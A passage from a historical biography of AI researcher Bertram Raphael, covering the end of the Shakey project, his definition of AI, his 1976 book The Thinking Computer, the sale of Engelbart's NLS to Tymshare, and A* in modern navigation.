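SRI's researchers described their robots much more modestly. In a Shakey report quoted by Nilsson, they called the usual robot's environment "a dull sort of place" where time stood still until the robot moved. A robot could not accept a second problem before finishing the first, and most systems could not make plans with conditional or repeated steps.

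Hart said at a 2015 meeting in honour of Shakey that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". He was speaking decades later and at a celebration, so his comment is weak evidence of how the staff felt in 1970. SRI now cites Darrach's article as a sign of the attention Shakey attracted.

Other outsiders had different concerns. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI was impossible in principle. A general asked whether the researchers could mount a 36-inch blade on the robot. A teacher visiting with a school group assumed that the robot was a hobby and asked the researchers what their real jobs were. Union representatives visited the laboratory to ask whether robots would take jobs, and Hart said in 2017 that the representatives had been the most accurate in the long run.

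### A definition of AI

In 1971 Donald Michie, the British researcher whose puzzle program had influenced A*, credited Raphael with defining AI as a collective name for "problems which we do not yet know how to solve properly ...". The website Quote Investigator identifies this as the earliest known expression of what people now call the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as AI once a computer can do it.

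The definition has this result because it depends on what programmers know how to do, not on the kind of task. Finding a route for Shakey was an AI problem in 1966. Once A* and its proof existed, anyone could program a computer to find a shortest path, so under Raphael's definition the problem no longer belonged to AI. The same would be true of any problem that AI fully solved. People who mention the AI effect today are often complaining that the field gets no credit for its successes, but Raphael's definition includes no such complaint.

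The word "properly" allows for partial success. QA3 could plan two or three steps, but few people would have said it had solved planning. The wording comes second-hand from Michie, so it is hard to tell whether Raphael meant it as a serious definition or a joke.

### The end of Shakey's funding, and Vienna

The center depended heavily on ARPA funding. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Peter Hart, part 2* (2018), Hart guessed that the agency supplied perhaps 80 per cent of the money. Nilsson recalled that ARPA renewed the Shakey contract through 1971 and then said "no more robots". The project ended in 1972.

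Hart blamed the 1969 Mansfield amendment, which required research funded by the Defense Department to have a direct military purpose. The amendment cannot be the whole explanation, because ARPA supported Shakey for about two more years after it passed. Nilsson's history describes a broader shift at ARPA towards applied work in the early 1970s, in which basic robot research lost support. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher, recalled that the agency's AI money went instead to speech understanding and to programs built around expert knowledge. The amendment probably contributed to these choices without requiring them.

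Raphael, Hart, Nilsson and Duda had wanted to follow Shakey with an office assistant, which they called the "general factotum". It would have managed schedules, handled papers and helped with other daily tasks. They had not decided on its physical form, and it might not have had wheels. Hart recalled that the idea appealed to him personally because one or two secretaries served 30 or 40 people at SRI and he wanted more help. ARPA refused to pay for it. Hart, who had left SRI long before, understood that a much later SRI programme with a similar aim had led to the voice assistant Siri.

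The group next proposed a system to help technicians maintain complex military equipment such as fighter aircraft. Hart recalled that ARPA rejected this too, but Nilsson recalled that it accepted a project of this kind, the "computer-based consultant". Nilsson is more likely to be right, because his history has a section on the project. A computer would plan the work and a person would carry it out in place of the robot, so the researchers could continue working on planning and vision. Nilsson said in 2017 that the project kept the group going for a couple of years, until ARPA "saw through that".

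Some of the planning research continued after work on Shakey ended. Earl Sacerdoti, a Stanford graduate student at SRI, had hoped to use his planner ABSTRIPS on the robot. ABSTRIPS first made a rough plan that satisfied only the most important preconditions of each action, then added the others in stages. This reduced the search because the program didn't have to consider every detail from the start. Sacerdoti published the work in 1973.

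Raphael's term as director ended that year. He taught in Vienna during 1973 and 1974 as a Senior Fulbright Lecturer, a post under the US government's international exchange programme.

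## The Thinking Computer, later management posts and recognition, 1976 to 2026

Raphael's only book for general readers, *The Thinking Computer: Mind Inside Matter* (1976), appeared two years after his Fulbright post in Vienna ended. It has 322 pages and went through at least nine printings. W. H. Freeman published it in a series of psychology books. Raphael also presented the book's argument to computer hobbyists in the magazine *Creative Computing*. His article *The Thinking Computer* (1977), reprinted in an anthology from the magazine, consists largely of material from the book.

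### Two myths about computers

The article opens with the widespread belief that computers are inherently stupid. Raphael thought this belief kept people from considering how smarter computers might help them, and he traced it to two myths.

The first was that a computer is only a big, fast arithmetic machine. Raphael told his readers to count the basic operations listed in any computer's reference manual. They would find perhaps ten or twenty that resembled arithmetic, such as ADD and DIVIDE, and one or two hundred that did not, such as MOVE, TEST and MATCH. He preferred to call the computer a general-purpose machine for manipulating symbols. His own SIR program fits this description. When it worked out how many fingers John has, it mostly matched words and followed links, and the only arithmetic was multiplying 5 by 2.

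The second myth was that a computer can do only what someone tells it to do. Raphael traced this to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She argued that the machine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Raphael dated her remark to 1842, but her notes appeared in 1843.

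Raphael agreed that Lovelace's claim was literally true, since a computer needs a program and follows it exactly unless a circuit fails. But he denied that this limits how intelligent a computer can be, because the instructions might tell it how to learn or invent. On this view, Lovelace had described the job of AI researchers, which was to work out those instructions.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM in the 1950s, shows what Raphael meant. Samuel told the program how to adjust how much weight it gave to different features of a position, and it learned to play better than he did. It followed his instructions throughout, but he had not told it which moves to make.

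Alan Turing had answered Lovelace in 1950, partly by pointing out that machines often surprised him. Raphael's reply is stronger in one respect, because it does not depend on anyone being surprised. It shows that following instructions does not rule out intelligence, but not that people can write instructions good enough to produce it. To support that further claim, Raphael pointed to what AI programs could already do.

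### What AI could do in 1976

Raphael wrote that AI research was enabling computers to use many problem-solving methods, communicate in ordinary English, perceive the physical world, and combine these abilities in flexible, useful systems. He was describing work already under way, whereas Minsky had predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive within eight years.

Raphael's list still favored the programs he knew best. Together, SIR and Shakey had the abilities on it, but only in the limited settings their programmers had prepared.

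Raphael illustrated everyday problem solving with the example of a Mr Pollack, who is driving to a ski resort when a snowstorm forces him to fit new tyre chains. He has never done this before, so he divides the job into smaller questions: whether the chains go on the front or rear wheels, whether to jack up the car or drive onto the chains, which side faces up, and how the links fasten. Raphael thought it unlikely that people solve such problems by turning the facts into axioms and proving theorems.

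This answer is striking because Raphael had proposed a theorem prover for SIR1 and worked on question answering by proof at SRI. He was describing how people think, so he could still have considered proof a good method for computers. But his group had also moved towards less formal methods when STRIPS replaced the theorem prover QA3 as Shakey's planner. When STRIPS could not yet carry out a useful action, it treated the action's unmet preconditions as new problems to solve, much as Mr Pollack does. Raphael was especially interested in informal methods because they seemed to work on problems the person had never met, whereas most scientific methods applied only to a narrow class of problems, such as one type of differential equation.

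Raphael worried that the myths would lead to missed opportunities. He compared repeating them to giving someone a jigsaw puzzle and saying that the pieces do not fit together. Few people would try very hard to solve it, and he thought few would try to build a smart computer if they kept hearing that it was impossible. He expected thinking computers to provide new kinds of information, amusement and art.

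In his reply to Lovelace, Raphael does not warn about machines escaping human control or consider that a computer might follow its instructions exactly and still do something its programmer did not want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised the second danger in 1960. In 1976 W. H. Freeman also published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a much more critical book by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued that people should not hand certain decisions to computers even if computers became able to make them.

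### Engelbart's laboratory in trouble

In the same year, SRI was deciding what to do with another of its computing groups, the Augmentation Research Center. Its founder, Douglas Engelbart, had joined SRI in 1957 and wanted to use computers to help people solve complex problems together. His group built NLS, the oN-Line System, which let users edit text on a screen, follow links between documents, and work on the same document from different places. The group also invented the mouse to control it. Engelbart demonstrated NLS in San Francisco in December 1968, using a microwave link to the computer in Menlo Park. SRI's *A heritage of innovation Innovations in Computing* (2022) puts the audience at perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people.

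Raphael differed less sharply from Engelbart than the Computer History Museum's contrast between Engelbart and AI researchers suggests. The museum says AI researchers wanted to create a separate intelligence in the computer instead of strengthening human intelligence. Raphael recommended smarter computers because they could help people, and after Shakey he and his colleagues had proposed an automatic office assistant. But he wanted computers to adapt to people by understanding ordinary English, while Engelbart expected users to train, sometimes for a long time, to get the most from NLS.

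Both groups depended on ARPA, and both lost its support for their main projects in the early 1970s. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) dates the end of ARPA's funding for Engelbart's research to 1974, and links the laboratory's decline partly to its attempt to do research and run a public service on the same system. The laboratory ran the information centre for the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet developed. The centre's users wanted a reliable library, but Engelbart hoped they would adopt NLS, which his staff kept changing.

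Many of Engelbart's best engineers had already left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto. According to SRI, he in effect asked neighbouring laboratories to subsidise his own in his late 1975 budget request. They were willing, but 1976 was a poor year for the whole division and the full subsidy never came. By the end of that year, Engelbart's laboratory had shrunk from more than 40 people at one time to about 15 professionals and some support staff.

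### Who sold NLS?

Biographical summaries of Raphael say that in 1976 he sold NLS to Tymshare, a Cupertino company that rented out time on its computers. This overstates his responsibility for the sale, and the date is probably wrong.

SRI owned NLS, and *Guide to the SRI ARC/NIC records* (Feinler, 2011) attributes the decision to sell it to SRI's management. Elizabeth Feinler ran the network information centre and worked in Engelbart's laboratory, so she knew the events at first hand. She writes that some organisations had learned to use NLS and wanted to pay for continued access, but that SRI, as a non-profit institute, could not offer it as a commercial product. The government owned the computer NLS ran on and did not allow commercial use, and the contracts that provided the machine had ended. SRI puts more weight on the laboratory's falling income and the possible market value of its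 software.

Raphael may have managed the transfer for SRI, which would explain why the summaries credit him with the sale. But Bardini and Friedewald do not mention him in their history of the laboratory's collapse, and Feinler describes the negotiation as between SRI and Tymshare.

Feinler, Bardini and Friedewald, and the Computer History Museum all date the sale to 1977. SRI dates it to the beginning of 1978 and lists Tymshare among the companies that licensed the mouse that year. An agreement in 1977 that took effect around the new year would fit all of these accounts. The introduction to Engelbart's *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop* puts him at Tymshare from January 1977, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts and may be a year too early.

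SRI removed Engelbart as director of the laboratory in late 1976. If Raphael became involved then, the summaries may combine the start of his involvement with the later sale.

### How Engelbart saw it

In a 1994 conversation for the Smithsonian, *Interview with Douglas Engelbart*, Engelbart recalled hearing in the autumn of 1976 that SRI wanted to get his laboratory "going in the right direction" and was replacing him. He called it "a horrible jolt", which came about six weeks after his house had burned down. He did not name the person who told him. He said he had felt since then as if his career were in Siberia, outside every organisation and without research funding.

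He spoke more calmly of the sale in remarks published by the Bootstrap Institute, which he later founded. He said the research money had dried up, SRI could not support the group from its own funds, and "we" managed to get NLS auctioned off to Tymshare. His use of "we" suggests he saw the sale partly as a way to keep the system and its remaining staff together.

Feinler recalls that SRI first planned to send most of the staff to Tymshare and keep a few researchers, including Engelbart, whose work Tymshare would pay for. The staff hoped to stay together, and many were reluctant to move to Tymshare. They did not want to work for a second prospective bidder either, so they formed their own company to bid for NLS. Venture capital was much harder to find then, and they could not raise enough money.

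Their attempt did change the final deal, which no longer included research services from SRI. Engelbart and many of his colleagues went to Tymshare, which renamed the system Augment, and others left for different work. Feinler's information centre stayed at SRI. The Computer History Museum judges that Tymshare had little interest in Engelbart's larger goals.

### Hewlett-Packard and after

Raphael was a research manager at Hewlett-Packard, the computer and electronics company in Palo Alto, from 1980 to 1990. Biographical summaries do not name the programmes he managed. He then helped run Compass Point Travel in Mountain View until 1997.

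He published almost all his research before he took these posts. It runs from the SIR thesis and the comparison of list-processing languages in 1964, through the A* article and the papers on robot planning, to a 1974 survey of new programming languages for AI that he wrote with Daniel Bobrow. He published little during the 1980s, when companies began selling AI systems and the field grew quickly.

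### Recognition

Raphael's former colleagues received more individual recognition than he did. Minsky won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969. Nilsson became president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1982. Students learned A* from his 1971 and 1980 textbooks, and his 2010 history is one of the main sources on the work at SRI, including Raphael's. Hart wrote a standard textbook on pattern recognition with Richard Duda and recorded long oral histories for the Computer History Museum. Rosen received credit mainly for starting and leading the Shakey project, and Hart and Nilsson helped write his memorial in 2003.

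Raphael recorded an oral history for the IEEE, the engineering society that had published the A* article. Most of his recognition has come through work he shared with others. The names on that article are listed alphabetically rather than by contribution, and readers see Raphael's name less often because the usual short citation, "Hart et al.", omits it.

Later honours for Shakey went to the robot and the project. Carnegie Mellon University's Robot Hall of Fame admitted Shakey in 2004, and in 2017 the IEEE named it a Milestone, an honour for technical achievements at least 25 years old. Hart and Nilsson told stories about the project at the Milestone ceremony, and much of what the public heard there about Raphael came from them.

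His 1971 definition of AI also attracted new attention in June 2024, when Quote Investigator published its history of the AI effect.

### A* today

A* is still a common method for finding routes in robotics, computer games and mapping software. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package for mobile robots, includes several planners based on it. One uses Hybrid A*, a version that researchers developed for Stanford's entry in a 2007 race for self-driving cars organised by DARPA, ARPA's successor.

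Shakey could turn on the spot, so it could follow straight lines between waypoints. A car cannot move sideways or turn sharply, so the shortest line on a map may be impossible to drive. Hybrid A* therefore records the vehicle's direction as well as its position, and expands each state only along curves the vehicle can follow.

Hybrid A* estimates the remaining cost in two ways. One estimate accounts for the vehicle's turning circle but not for obstacles, and the other does the reverse. In principle, neither exceeds the true cost, which is the condition Hart identified for A*, so the planner can safely use whichever is higher. To keep the search manageable, Hybrid A* treats slightly different positions in the same small cell as one, so it may discard the start of the best path. It gives up the original A*'s guarantee of a cheapest path on a fixed graph in exchange for routes that a real vehicle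 can drive.
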